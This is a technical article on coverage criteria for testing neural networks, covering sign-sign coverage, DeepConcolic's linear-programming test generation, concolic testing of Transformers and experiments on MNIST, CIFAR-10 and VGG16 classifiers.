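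The method of generating tests can reduce the problem in practice. The first generator for these criteria looked for a second input as close as possible to the first, which tends to limit such side effects. Measuring SS coverage on an existing collection of images offers no such protection, and a reader cannot tell from the coverage figure which kind of test set was used.

### From neurons to features

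A single neuron may not correspond to anything meaningful in the input, so the later definitions replace neurons with features. A feature $\psi_{k,i}$ is any chosen set of neurons in layer $k$. If every set contains one neuron, the definitions reduce to those above.

For a feature with several neurons, a sign change means that every neuron in the set changes sign, and no sign change ($nsc$) means that none does. If only some of them change, neither statement is true. SS coverage of a feature pair $(\psi_{k,i}, \psi_{k+1,j})$ then requires

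$$sc(\psi_{k,i},x_1,x_2) \ \wedge \ nsc(P_k \setminus \psi_{k,i},x_1,x_2) \ \wedge \ sc(\psi_{k+1,j},x_1,x_2)$$

with $P_k$ standing for all the neurons of layer $k$ together.

For instance, let the feature be $\{n_{2,1}, n_{2,3}\}$ in the toy network. Between the inputs (2.5, −1) and (−2, −1), the sum of $n_{2,1}$ goes from 9 to −9 and that of $n_{2,3}$ from −3.5 to 1, while $n_{2,2}$ stays at 2. Both neurons in the feature change sign, and $n_{3,1}$ goes from 4 to −13, so the inputs cover the pair formed by the feature and $n_{3,1}$. The definition permits one neuron in the feature to switch off as the other switches on, although it is unclear in what sense the feature would then have appeared or disappeared. Value changes extend to features more naturally, since $g$ can compare the whole vector of the feature's values between the two inputs.

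The user can supply the features or derive them from the network's structure. In a convolutional network, an obvious choice is to treat each feature map as one feature. A feature map is the grid of neurons produced by one filter, and its neurons respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image. One network that Sun and colleagues tested has 20 filters and 11,520 neurons in its first convolutional layer, and 40 filters and 2,560 neurons in its second. Choosing one neuron from each layer gives over 29 million possible pairs, though the network connects only some of them. Choosing one feature map from each gives only 800. Usman and colleagues also measured the four criteria on feature maps, so that the criteria could be used on large networks.

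Even with features, the criteria still restrict the type of network. Sekhon and Fleming objected in 2019 that the criteria assume a fully connected feedforward network and do not generalise to recurrent networks or to attention networks, which weigh different parts of their input against each other. The work on convolutional networks shows that full connection is unnecessary. But the criteria need ordered layers, with conditions in one layer and decisions in the next, and the sign change is designed for ReLU. A recurrent network also feeds values from one time step into the next, which creates dependencies over time that these pairs do not represent.

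### Stronger and weaker criteria

Huang and colleagues call criterion A weaker than criterion B if every test suite that reaches 100% coverage under B also reaches 100% under A.

Neuron coverage is weaker than SS coverage in the sense that a test suite cannot reach 100% SS coverage if it leaves any hidden neuron unactivated. Such a neuron has sign −1 for every test, so its sign never changes between two tests. Every SS requirement that involves the neuron, as either the condition or the decision, needs such a change, so the suite meets none of them.

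The proof applies only to neuron coverage at a threshold of zero. A neuron can change sign without ever being among the most active in its layer, so full SS coverage does not guarantee full neuron coverage at a scaled threshold of 0.75.

The ordering also does not apply to partial coverage. If a network has hidden layers of 10, 10, 100 and 100 neurons, and the only gap in the tests is one neuron in the first hidden layer that never becomes active, the suite misses 1 of 220 requirements for neuron coverage (0.45%) but only 10 of 11,100 for SS coverage (0.09%). Its SS coverage is therefore higher than its neuron coverage, even though SS is the stronger criterion.

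Sun and colleagues also prove that, for a suitable $g$, several DeepGauge criteria are weaker than criteria based on value changes. To compare k-multisection coverage with SV coverage, they let $g$ be true if the decision neuron's value for the second test falls in a particular section of its training range, regardless of its value for the first test. A suite that never reaches the section then cannot achieve full SV coverage. They use similar functions for boundary coverage (with only the upper bound) and top-k coverage.

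These proofs mainly show how flexible $g$ is. Each function in the k-multisection proof represents one section, so covering 1,000 sections would take 1,000 different functions. A more ordinary choice of $g$, such as doubling the value, does not necessarily guarantee that the tests reach any particular section.

Safety coverage, developed by Matthew Wicker, Xiaowei Huang and Marta Kwiatkowska, is at the top of the ordering. It divides the input space into small boxes and requires a test in each. In the definition by Huang and colleagues, all inputs in a box have the same activation pattern, but there are other ways to choose the boxes. One is "boxing clever", a method by Rob Ashmore and Matthew Hill of Dstl that was originally for designing training datasets.

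If the boxes are small enough, safety coverage amounts to an exhaustive search. Their size $\tau$ must satisfy

$$\tau < \frac{2\ell}{\hbar}$$

where $\ell$ is the minimum confidence gap, roughly the smallest margin by which the network prefers one label to another, and $\hbar$ is the Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly its output can change with the input. The tests then find an adversarial example if there is one, so finding none proves that the network is safe in this respect. None of the neuron-based criteria gives such a guarantee. But dividing the range of each pixel in an MNIST image into just two intervals would already create $2^{784}$ boxes, or about $10^{236}$, so full safety coverage is out of reach for realistic inputs.

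Sun and colleagues argue that SS coverage is weaker than safety coverage because safety coverage goes through all possible activation patterns, while SS coverage needs only some of them. This holds only if every SS requirement can be met. Some cannot be met if a neuron in the second hidden layer or later has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the neuron's sum is never negative either, and no test can change its sign. SS coverage can then never reach 100%, even if safety coverage does. Leaving such requirements out of the count would make the claim hold, but identifying them all is hard. In the DeepConcolic paper, Sun and colleagues state that deciding whether any test suite can meet a given requirement is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast for every case.

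A stronger criterion does not necessarily find more defects, because the ordering of criteria is not based on defects. For example, the DeepXplore paper describes an imaginary classifier that mistakes a red-nosed clown for a car. Suppose that its "nose" and "red" neurons are in the same layer. Tests can flip each neuron while the other stays off. SS coverage does not require an image that activates both, so a suite could in principle cover every pair without including the clown. MC/DC has the same limit in ordinary software, since it does not require every combination of conditions.

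A small experiment also provides evidence against using SS coverage to choose between existing test suites. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reports SS coverage for 200 test suites of 1,000 inputs each, on a classifier of small colour photographs. The rank correlation between SS coverage and the share of adversarial examples in a suite was −0.54, so suites with more failures tended to have lower coverage. The experiment used only one network and one method of creating adversarial examples, and it does not show whether generating new tests to increase SS coverage would reveal more failures.

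### Counting the requirements

One of the digit classifiers that Sun and colleagues tested has hidden layers of 78, 62, 73 and 47 neurons. Neuron coverage has one requirement for each, or 260 in total. The DeepConcolic paper defines SS coverage over pairs of adjacent hidden layers, which gives

$$78 \times 62 + 62 \times 73 + 73 \times 47 = 4{,}836 + 4{,}526 + 3{,}431 = 12{,}793$$

requirements, about 49 times as many. If every layer were twice as wide, neuron coverage would have twice as many requirements and SS coverage four times as many.

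The total number of pairs also depends on the layers included. In their first experiments, Sun and colleagues included the ten output neurons, which add 470 pairs and bring the total to 13,263. The 784 input pixels would add another 61,152, more than four times that total. Sun and colleagues left the input layer out of their reported coverage because its pairs would have dominated the results and are easier to cover than deeper pairs.

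The number of tests need not grow as fast as the number of requirements, because two tests that flip one condition neuron can cover its pairs with every decision neuron that flips at the same time. Full SS coverage still needs at least 79 tests, which matches the $n + 1$ of ordinary MC/DC. For each of the 78 neurons in the first hidden layer, the suite needs two tests between which only that neuron changes sign within its layer. If each test is a point and a line joins the two tests chosen for each neuron, the 78 lines cannot form a loop, because a loop would flip each of its neurons only once, but returning to the starting test must restore every sign. Joining points by 78 lines without a loop takes at least 79 points. The first generator worked through the requirements one by one, without minimising the number of tests, and produced 13,235 pairs of tests for the network.

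Ordinary images are unlikely to meet many SS requirements, because two of them usually differ in the signs of many neurons. As a rough illustration, suppose that each of the other 77 neurons in the first hidden layer independently has a 20% probability of changing sign between two images. The chance that all 77 keep their signs is $0.8^{77}$, or about 1 in 29 million. A suite of 1,000 images contains about 500,000 pairs, and probably none of them would be suitable. If the probability were 10%, about 150 pairs would be suitable. Usman and colleagues measured 0% SS coverage on suites of 800 MNIST images, whether the images came from one digit or from all ten. High SS coverage therefore generally requires purpose-made tests, usually created by slightly changing an existing image.

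Measuring this coverage also takes more computation than measuring single-neuron coverage, because the tester must compare pairs of tests. The 10,000 MNIST test images form almost 50 million pairs. The 2020 study left SS coverage out of its main experiments because of the computation it requires.

To reduce the work, Sun and colleagues propose keeping only the $\kappa$ condition neurons with the largest weights in absolute value for each decision neuron, because these probably have the most influence. With $\kappa = 10$, each of the 192 decision neurons in the digit classifier (including the output neurons) has ten requirements, so the total falls from 13,263 to 1,920, a reduction of about 86%. In their experiments, the reduced criterion gave broadly similar coverage and a similar share of adversarial examples.

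In the toy network, the shortcut with $\kappa = 1$ would also avoid the misleading SS example. The weights into $n_{3,1}$ are 2, −7 and 1, so the shortcut would drop the pair $(n_{2,1}, n_{3,1})$ and keep $(n_{2,2}, n_{3,1})$, whose condition neuron caused the flip. But a neuron with a small weight can have more influence than one with a large weight if its output varies widely, because a neuron's contribution is its weight times its output.

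The shortcut also weakens the link to neuron coverage. A neuron in the first hidden layer may not have one of the ten largest weights into any neuron of the next layer. If pairs with input pixels do not count either, that neuron appears in no requirement, and a test suite can reach 100% coverage without activating it.

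## Concolic test generation in DeepConcolic

Two ordinary images almost never meet an SS requirement, so a tester who wants high SS coverage has to construct suitable inputs. DeepConcolic, which Sun and colleagues presented in 2018, constructs them with a version of concolic testing, a method researchers developed for ordinary programs in 2005.

### Concolic testing of programs

Random tests rarely reach code that runs only for one input value. *DART* (Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen, 2005) describes an early testing tool for C programs and gives the example of a function that crashes if x ≠ y and 2x = x + 10. The second condition holds only for x = 10, so a random 32-bit value of x would trigger the crash about once in four billion tries.

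DART finds the crash on its second run. It first runs the function on random values, x = 269167349 and y = 889801541, and records the outcome of each branch as a formula over the inputs. Here the formulas are x ≠ y and 2x ≠ x + 10. Together they form the path constraint, which describes every input that would take the same path. DART then negates the last formula and passes x ≠ y and 2x = x + 10 to a constraint solver. The solver returns x = 10 with the old value of y, and the next run crashes. On longer programs, DART repeats this cycle, negating one branch at a time.

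*CUTE* (Sen, Marinov and Agha, 2005) extended the method to programs with pointers and linked data structures, and its tool found two previously unknown errors in a popular C library. The word "concolic" comes from the tool's name and stands for cooperative concrete and symbolic execution.

The concrete run also supplies values for expressions that the solver cannot handle. DART's solver supports only linear constraints, so if a program multiplies two inputs, DART replaces the product with its value in the current run and marks the search as incomplete. If it never has to do this and runs out of branches to negate, it can report that it has explored every feasible path. Large programs have far too many paths for that, and Sen, in a 2009 talk also titled *DART*, named this path explosion as a primary challenge in scaling the method. According to *ConcoLixir* (2026), concolic testing tools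 for Python still lose symbolic information at some function calls and encounter constraints that their solvers cannot handle well.

### One linear program for each activation pattern

The code of a neural network has few useful branches, but each ReLU behaves like one. DeepConcolic therefore treats the activation pattern as the path. Once an input fixes the pattern, the network is linear, and linear constraints can describe all the inputs that share the pattern. For a chosen pattern $ap'$, which marks each neuron as active (true) or inactive (false), the constraints are

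$$u_{k,i} = b_{k,i} + \sum_j w_{k-1,j,i}\, v_{k-1,j}$$

$$\begin{aligned} u_{k,i} \ge 0 \ \text{ and } \ v_{k,i} = u_{k,i} \quad & \text{if } ap'_{k,i} \text{ is true} \\ u_{k,i} < 0 \ \text{ and } \ v_{k,i} = 0 \quad & \text{if } ap'_{k,i} \text{ is false} \end{aligned}$$

The weights and biases are known numbers. The unknowns are the input and the values $u$ and $v$ that it produces.

Many inputs may satisfy these constraints, and DeepConcolic looks for the one closest to an existing test $t$. It minimises a number $d$ such that

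$$-d \le x(i) - t(i) \le d \quad \text{for every entry } i \text{ of the input}$$

which makes $d$ the L∞ distance between the new input $x$ and $t$. Minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints is a linear program, a type of problem that solvers handle efficiently. The method does not work for the L2 and L0 distances, which are not linear.

To activate a neuron, DeepConcolic reverses its sign and keeps the signs of all neurons in earlier layers, much as DART negates one branch of a path and keeps the earlier ones. It leaves the rest of the network out of the linear program because other neurons in the same layer or in later layers cannot affect the target.

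The toy network from the previous sections is small enough to solve by hand. For an input $(a, b)$, its first hidden layer has the sums $4a + b$, $-2b$ and $b - a$. DeepConcolic counts a sum of exactly zero as active, so the input (0.1, 0) activates every hidden neuron except $n_{2,3}$ and $n_{3,3}$.

Activating $n_{2,3}$ requires only $b - a \ge 0$, since no hidden layer comes before it. At the seed, $b - a$ is −0.1. Changing each entry by at most $d$ can raise the difference by at most $2d$, so the smallest sufficient $d$ is 0.05. The program lowers $a$ and raises $b$ by that amount, which gives (0.05, 0.05).

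For $n_{3,3}$, the three neurons in the first hidden layer must also keep their signs. With those signs, the neuron's sum is $-(4a + b) + 4(-2b) = -4a - 9b$, which is −0.4 at the seed. Changing both entries by $d$ raises the sum by at most $13d$, so $d$ must be at least $0.4/13 \approx 0.031$. The nearest solution is about (0.069, −0.031), which keeps the three signs. Together, the seed and these two new tests give 100% neuron coverage.

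In both solutions, the target neuron's sum is exactly zero. The neuron counts as active but outputs zero, so neither test would cover it under a definition of neuron coverage that requires a positive output. Minimising the distance generally produces tests on such boundaries, because going past the boundary would change the input more than necessary.

The programs are quick to solve for small networks. Sun and colleagues measured their size and solving time for SS requirements on the digit classifier with hidden layers of 78, 62, 73 and 47 neurons. The program for a pair of neurons in the first two hidden layers had 864 variables and 3,294 constraints, and took 0.58 seconds to solve on a laptop. The program for a pair linking the last hidden layer to the output layer had 1,046 variables and took 0.91 seconds. At these speeds, solving one program for each of the classifier's 13,263 pairs would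 take just under three hours.

### A language for coverage requirements

DeepConcolic accepts any criterion that a user can write in a small logical language, a fragment of quantified linear arithmetic over the rationals, whereas earlier tools had a separate generator for each criterion. Formulas in this language have three levels. The bottom level adds and subtracts constants and constant multiples of neuron values, but cannot multiply two neuron values, which keeps the arithmetic linear. The middle level compares these sums with zero and combines the comparisons with "and" and "not". It can also count how many statements in a list are true and compare the count with a whole number. The top level puts "there exists" or "for all" in front of the formula, ranging over one input or two.

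Neuron coverage then has one requirement for each hidden neuron:

$$\exists x.\ u[x]_{k,i} \ge 0$$

SS coverage requires two inputs because it compares signs between them. Neuron boundary coverage requires one input with $u[x]_{k,i} - h_{k,i} > 0$ and another with $u[x]_{k,i} - l_{k,i} < 0$, where $h$ and $l$ are the neuron's upper and lower bounds. These bounds apply to the weighted sum before ReLU, so the lower bound can be negative and a test can fall below it. No test could fall below a bound of zero on the ReLU output. The counting expression could also state top-k coverage, by requiring that fewer than $k$ neurons in the layer have a higher value than this one.

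A test suite satisfies a "there exists" requirement if at least one of its tests, or pairs of tests, makes the formula true. Sun and colleagues state two complexity results without proof. One is that checking whether a suite satisfies a requirement takes time polynomial in the size of the suite, because the tester can run every test once and evaluate the formula for each test or pair of tests.

Deciding whether any test suite can satisfy the requirement is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because, given the right activation pattern for each input, a linear program can quickly confirm that suitable inputs exist. Finding the right patterns is difficult because the number of candidates can double with every additional neuron. DeepConcolic avoids the general problem by trying only patterns close to those of tests it has already run.

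### The test generation loop

DeepConcolic starts with a set of requirements and a test suite that may contain only one input. It then repeats these steps:

1. Remove the requirements that the suite already satisfies.
2. Use concrete runs to choose the most promising combination of an existing test and an unmet requirement.
3. Search for a new input that meets this requirement, starting from this test.
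4. Add the new input to the suite if it is valid, meaning that it lies within a distance $b$ of some reference input with a known label.
5. If it is not valid, choose and search again until a cost limit, then record the requirement as failed.

The loop ends when the tool has met or abandoned every requirement. The list of failures does not separate requirements that no input can meet from those that would have taken too much computation, and both kinds lower the final coverage figure.

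The choice in the second step depends on the criterion. For neuron coverage, DeepConcolic looks for the inactive neuron whose sum is closest to zero in any existing test. Comparing raw sums would be misleading, since their typical size differs between layers. Sun and colleagues give an example in which the lowest sums are −10 in one layer and −100 in the next. A neuron at −2 in the second layer is then arguably closer to activation than one at −1 in the first. The tool therefore ranks neurons by

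$$c_k \cdot u_{k,i}[x]$$

where $c_k$ is a scaling factor for layer $k$, estimated from a large sample of inputs.

The scaling factor changes the ranking even in the toy network. For the seed (0.1, 0), the inactive neurons $n_{2,3}$ and $n_{3,3}$ have sums of −0.1 and −0.4, so a ranking without scaling would choose $n_{2,3}$. But the average absolute sum is about 0.17 in the first hidden layer and 0.8 in the second. Dividing by these averages gives −0.6 for $n_{2,3}$ and −0.5 for $n_{3,3}$, so $n_{3,3}$ ranks first. This ranking matches the linear programming results, in which $n_{3,3}$ needed a change of 0.031 and $n_{2,3}$ needed 0.05.

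For boundary coverage, DeepConcolic chooses the neuron closest to one of its bounds. For SS coverage, it takes a decision neuron and chooses the condition neuron whose sum is closest to zero, assuming it will be the easiest to flip.

The loop can build new tests from earlier generated ones, so several small changes could together take an image far from the original. The validity check in the fourth step therefore measures a new test's distance from the reference inputs, for instance the training set, rather than from the test the search started with.

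DeepConcolic's main loop is designed only to increase coverage, so any adversarial examples it finds are by-products. A robustness oracle compares each test's label with that of the nearest reference input only after the loop has finished. DeepXplore, by contrast, tries to activate new neurons and find disagreements between networks at the same time. DeepConcolic's results are therefore more informative about the coverage criterion, although the choice of a nearby starting point also influences them.

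### What an infeasible program rules out

For an SS requirement, the linear program includes the two sign changes and also fixes the signs of all neurons in the layers before the condition neuron. Solving the programs for decision neuron $n_{3,1}$ of the toy network, starting from the seed (0.1, 0), gives the following results.

| Condition neuron | Its sum at the seed | Nearest solution | L∞ distance |
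|---|---|---|---|
| $n_{2,2}$ | 0 | none | – |
| $n_{2,3}$ | −0.1 | none | – |
| $n_{2,1}$ | 0.4 | just beyond (0.02, −0.08) | 0.08 |

DeepConcolic would use its ranking to try the three in this order, so the first two attempts would fail. When $n_{2,2}$ switches off, only $n_{2,1}$ feeds $n_{3,1}$, and it does so with a positive weight, so $n_{3,1}$ cannot become negative. A condition neuron's closeness to zero indicates how easily it can flip, but not whether the decision neuron can flip with it.

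In the case of $n_{2,3}$, this neuron must become active, so $b \ge a$. The neurons $n_{2,2}$ and $n_{2,1}$ must stay active, so $b \le 0$ and $4a + b \ge 0$. Only (0, 0) satisfies all three constraints. At that point the sum of $n_{3,1}$ is zero, which still counts as positive, so the program has no solution.

Yet the requirement itself is easy to meet, for example with the inputs (−1, −0.01) and (0, −1). For (−1, −0.01), the sums in the first hidden layer are −4.01, 0.02 and 0.99, and $n_{3,1}$ has a sum of 0.85. For (0, −1), they are −1, 2 and −1, and $n_{3,1}$ has a sum of −14. Only $n_{2,3}$ changes sign in the first hidden layer, and $n_{3,1}$ also changes sign, so the two inputs cover the pair. Unlike in the failed attempt, $n_{2,1}$ is inactive in both tests.

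An infeasible linear program therefore rules out only one starting test with one pattern, and the requirement may still be satisfiable. Sun and colleagues write that linear programming can return an input pair "as long as one exists", which is true only for that starting test and pattern. To show that a pair of neurons cannot be covered, a tester would have to try every combination of signs for the other neurons. With 78 neurons in the first hidden layer, the other 77 have up to 2⁷⁷ combinations. Formal verification methods leave the signs open and use a solver to work through the cases, but Sun and colleagues note that these methods typically work only for networks with a few hundred hidden neurons.

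Changing the seed can make a requirement's linear program solvable, but the solution may be too far from the seed to keep. Starting from (0, −1), the linear program for $n_{2,3}$ and $n_{3,1}$ has the solution (−0.9375, −0.0625), which is 0.9375 away from the seed. If the seed were the only reference input and the permitted distance were 0.3, DeepConcolic would discard the new test and the requirement would stay uncovered. Coverage therefore depends on the seeds and the distance limit as well as on the network.

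### Searching without linear programming

For the L0 distance, DeepConcolic uses a global optimisation method that some of the same researchers had developed to measure robustness. The method searches for an input that meets the coverage requirement while changing as few pixels as possible. It was too slow for SS coverage, so Sun and colleagues left SS coverage out of their L0 experiments.

They also introduced a criterion that does not refer to individual neurons. A network $f$ has Lipschitz constant $c$ on a region $X$ if its output never changes by more than $c$ times the change in the input. The smallest valid constant is useful to know, because a large one means that small disturbances can have large effects, but computing it is NP-hard. Lipschitz coverage divides the input space into regions and asks, for each region, for two inputs that refute a proposed constant:

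$$\exists x_1, x_2 \in X.\ \|f(x_1) - f(x_2)\| - c \cdot \|x_1 - x_2\| > 0$$

The published formula uses the values of the input layer where $f(x_1)$ and $f(x_2)$ should be. This must be a mistake, because the formula would then compare the distance between two inputs with itself.

In the toy network, for instance, the second hidden layer outputs (0.8, 1.2, 0) for the input (0.1, 0) and (0.5, 0.75, 0) for the input (0.05, 0.05). The inputs are 0.05 apart in L∞ distance, and the largest change in the layer's outputs is 0.45, so any Lipschitz constant for the part of the network up to that layer must be at least 0.45 / 0.05 = 9.

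Meeting a Lipschitz requirement, unlike meeting a neuron requirement, shows that the network is steeper than $c$ somewhere in the region, so high coverage for a fixed $c$ is undesirable. If $c$ is a valid Lipschitz constant for a region, no pair of inputs there can meet the requirement, and full coverage is impossible.

DeepConcolic looks for such pairs with compass search, which needs no derivatives. The method tries a step up and a step down in each input direction, moves if the result improves, and shortens its steps when nothing helps. The search has three stages:

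1. Starting from a central input $t_0$, look within a radius $\Delta$ for an input $t_1$ whose output differs as much as possible from that of $t_0$.
2. If the pair does not refute $c$, fix the best $t_1$ and look within the same region for an input $t_2$ whose output differs as much as possible from that of $t_1$.
3. Keep replacing the fixed input with the best one found so far, until the ratio of output change to input change stops growing.

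The tool checks the ratio at every step and stops as soon as the ratio exceeds $c$. Otherwise it returns the largest ratio found, which is only a lower bound on the region's true constant, so a failed search does not show that $c$ is valid.

Networks with millions of neurons need a faster method, and for these Sun and colleagues developed a search that follows gradients. It takes an image $x_1$ from the dataset and creates a second image $x_2$ with the Fast Gradient Sign Method, a standard attack that shifts every pixel slightly in the direction most likely to cause an error. It then moves $x_2$ back and forth:

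$$x_2 \leftarrow x_2 - \epsilon \nabla f(x_2) \qquad \text{or} \qquad x_2 \leftarrow x_2 + \epsilon \nabla f(x_2)$$

For SS coverage, if any neuron that should keep its sign has changed sign, $x_2$ is too far from $x_1$, and the search moves it closer. If all of these neurons have kept their signs but the chosen pair has not yet flipped, the search moves $x_2$ further away. A binary search adjusts the step size $\epsilon$.

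This method can only succeed if a suitable input lies along the gradient's path, so a failure is weak evidence that the requirement cannot be met. The adversarial examples it finds are also harder to interpret. The search begins with an attack and follows the gradient of the whole network, not that of the two neurons, so some of the misclassifications may be due to the attack and not to the coverage criterion. Running the same attack without any coverage requirement would help to separate the two effects.

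### Whether optimisation is symbolic

Sun and colleagues describe all the search methods in DeepConcolic as symbolic analysis because optimisation, like constraint solving, works with a set of test cases in a single run. This stretches the term, since the symbolic part in DART and CUTE is a formula with unknown inputs that describes all the runs that take a certain path. Linear programming in DeepConcolic matches this closely because it considers every input with a given pattern at once and can show that none of them meets the requirement.

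Compass search does neither, because it runs the network on one concrete input after another and keeps the best result. The introduction to the same paper classifies other tools' gradient-based searches as concrete execution, and compass search seems no different. DeepConcolic clearly fits the original meaning of "concolic" only when it uses linear programming.

When the linear program has no solution, the tester knows that no input with that activation pattern will meet the test requirement. A failed compass or gradient search doesn't establish this, because the search may have stopped too early or covered the wrong region.

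### Later versions of the tool

By March 2021, DeepConcolic was part of a larger collection of testing tools. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) divides the search methods into two groups. The concolic methods are linear programming and the pixel-by-pixel search for L0, and the others are gradient search and fuzzing, which mutates inputs at random. The developers hoped to alternate fuzzing with symbolic search but had not yet done so.

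For linear programming, the user can now set a minimum change from the seed input. The tool adds a random amount to this minimum so that it explores more than the inputs closest to the seed. Another addition is an optional filter that rejects outliers by comparing each generated input with its nearest neighbours in the training data. The filter is mainly useful for data other than images, because any combination of pixel brightnesses is a possible image, but many combinations of the 561 sensor features in the tutorial's activity-recognition dataset could never occur.

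The later version also offers criteria based on features that the tool extracts from a layer's activity as a whole. Because these features are only approximations, the tool can solve a linear program and still produce an input that misses its target. In one run in the tutorial, ten attempts produced five new tests but did not increase coverage.

The tutorial also shows that linear programming quickly becomes computationally demanding on convolutional networks. For a medium-sized classifier of clothing images, the linear program for an SS requirement typically had more than 100,000 constraints. Ten attempts with a commercial solver took up to 15 minutes and produced three tests, with SS coverage of 0.0034%.

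The gradient method reached 1.37% in ten attempts on the same network, but the two figures are not comparable. For the gradient run, Berthier and colleagues relaxed the criterion to let a tenth of the condition neurons change sign instead of just one, and they included another layer. The tool prints both results as "SSC", so a reader who sees only the output could easily mistake the gradient result for a large improvement.

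The problem in the toy example also arose in another run, in which DeepConcolic tried 100 times to activate the remaining neurons of an activity-recognition network from a single seed. The linear programs had no solution. Berthier and colleagues conclude that no test within the permitted distance of the seed activates the target neuron. But the programs also fix the signs of neurons in earlier layers, so a test within that distance might still activate the target if it gives those neurons different signs.

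In that run, the network's hidden layers also applied ReLU internally, so DeepConcolic read only their final, non-negative outputs and counted all their neurons as active. This is why a single random input appeared to give more than 99% neuron coverage. If the linear programs used the same incorrect signs, they required every earlier neuron to be active at once, and perhaps no input near the seed satisfies that. According to the tutorial, neuron coverage is unsuitable for this network.

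### Newer concolic work on networks

Few researchers have worked on concolic testing for neural networks. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 studies, but its discussion of concolic testing covers only the two by Sun and colleagues. Far more of the test generators it reviews use gradients, random mutation or evolutionary search.

Guo and colleagues argue that current concolic methods represent a network's behaviour shallowly, because they describe it only by which neurons are active. They also argue that networks lack explicit control flow, which makes the symbolic encoding ambiguous and hard to scale. The concern about scale is well supported by the 100,000-constraint programs. The claim of ambiguity is less convincing for ReLU networks, where each activation pattern corresponds to an exact set of linear constraints. But it is unclear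 whether a new pattern represents anything a tester should care about. The survey recommends encodings that capture broader structure or meaning.

Searching directly for a wrong or changed output can avoid that question. For example, Huang and colleagues describe work on discrimination in which a failure is a pair of inputs that differ only in attributes such as gender or race but lead to different decisions.

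Hong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, also drop coverage as the goal. They test image classifiers, including small Transformers (attention-based networks). Their tool is closer to DART than DeepConcolic is. They rewrite the network as plain Python code, so its comparisons become ordinary branches. PyCT, a concolic tester for Python, records these branches, negates one and passes the resulting path constraint to a solver. The process stops when a new input changes the network's label.

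Attention involves exponentials, which the tool's solver does not handle. The tool therefore replaces the arguments of the exponentials with concrete values from the current run, as DART does with products of inputs. This makes the constraints approximate, so the tool runs the original network on every candidate input before reporting it.

A single run can leave many branches to try, and their order matters. Hong and colleagues estimate how strongly each neuron influences the output with SHAP, a method for attributing a prediction to its causes. They then rank a branch by

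$$(1-\alpha)\log_{10}(I + 10^{-12}) - \alpha\log_{10}(L+1)$$

where $I$ is the average influence of the neurons associated with the branch, $L$ is the length of the path leading to it, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

They ran the tool on 100 small colour photographs for each of five networks and allowed it to change the value of one colour channel of one pixel in each image. Within 15 minutes per image, it changed the label in 300 of the 500 cases. An evolutionary search that used only the network's outputs succeeded in 75. The largest network had about 15 million parameters, but the three Transformers had fewer than 400,000 each.

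On one of the Transformers, the ranking raised the number of successes from 56 to 60 out of 100 compared with trying branches in order of appearance, and cut the median time from 468 to 230 seconds, excluding the time to compute the SHAP values. The results suggest that path length matters much more than influence, to which Hong and colleagues attribute the gain. Ranking by path length alone also achieved 60 successes, with a median of 239 seconds, while ranking by influence alone achieved only 40.

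The results also depend on the tool being allowed to change only one number, which makes the solver's task much simpler than in DeepConcolic, where every pixel can vary. Random values for the chosen pixel succeeded in only 1–5% of tests, which suggests that the solver contributes. A stricter comparison would try all 256 values that a colour channel can take in an ordinary image file, which would take only 256 runs of the network.

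## What the experiments with feedforward networks found

In 2018 and 2019, Sun and colleagues published two sets of experiments, one on the MC/DC-style criteria and one on DeepConcolic. In both, they generated tests to raise coverage and then counted how many were adversarial examples.

### Ten small digit classifiers

To test the MC/DC-style criteria, Sun and colleagues trained ten fully connected networks on MNIST. They chose the architectures at random, with three to five hidden layers of 21 to 99 neurons, and every network reached at least 97% accuracy on validation images. For each pair of neurons, they used linear programming to look for two inputs that would cover it, and each linear program took under a second. A pair of inputs counted as adversarial if the network labeled them differently.

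| Criterion | Coverage across the ten networks | Adversarial share of test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SS | 86.7–100% | 5.8–18.9% |
| VS | 99.1–100% | 5.0–15.8% |
| SV | 98.3–100% | 2.4–6.7% |
| VV | 93.9–100% | 4.5–21.1% |

SS coverage tended to be lower in deeper networks. It was at least 99.7% in the three networks with three hidden layers, and the three networks with coverage below 90% all had five hidden layers. Within a network, pairs in deeper layers could also be harder to cover. Most of the adversarial examples came from testing the middle layers.

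VS and VV coverage were easier to reach than their definitions suggest because, to save time, Sun and colleagues did not specify how the condition neuron had to change. As a result, two inputs that flipped a decision neuron's sign without changing any signs in the previous layer could cover that neuron's pairs with every condition neuron at once.

Sun and colleagues propose counting a network as robust if it has high coverage and a low adversarial share. But the adversarial share depends heavily on the coverage criterion. In the first network, SV and VV coverage both reached 100%, but the adversarial share was 6.7% for SV and 21.1% for VV. The proposed measure can therefore at best compare networks tested with the same criterion and generator.

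### Larger image classifiers

For larger networks, Sun and colleagues used gradient search. On a convolutional classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, they reached more than 90% SS coverage. Tests aimed at deeper layers produced adversarial examples with smaller changes to the image.

They also tested VGG16, a large classifier of general photographs trained on ImageNet, with 2,000 randomly sampled feature pairs. A condition feature could be any set of neurons that made up no more than a given share of its layer. Adversarial examples made up 10.5%, 13.6% and 14.6% of the test suites when this limit was 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%, respectively. In one example, VGG16 classified a slightly altered image of a traffic light as a lipstick. The changes to each pixel were very small, but around half of the pixels changed.

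The rise from 10.5% to 14.6% does not show that larger features are better at exposing faults. The adversarial examples for larger features were also further from the original images, and larger changes are more likely to alter a label regardless of why they were made. The same problem affects a run that combined SV coverage with neuron boundary coverage. Its adversarial share was 22.7%, but its average L∞ distance was 3.49, much greater than in the SS runs.

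Sun and colleagues give no coverage percentage for VGG16. The SS requirement was also much looser for VGG16 than for the small networks, because its first convolutional layer has about 3.2 million neurons and even the 0.1% limit would let more than 3,000 of them change sign together.

### DeepConcolic against DeepXplore

Sun and colleagues compared the neuron coverage that DeepConcolic and DeepXplore reached from one randomly chosen image. They tested all three of DeepXplore's ways of altering an image: changing the lighting, covering part of the image, and blacking out small patches.

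| Dataset | DeepConcolic, L∞ | DeepConcolic, L0 | DeepXplore |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.60% | 95.91% | 80.77–82.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.98% | 98.63% | 77.56–83.25% |

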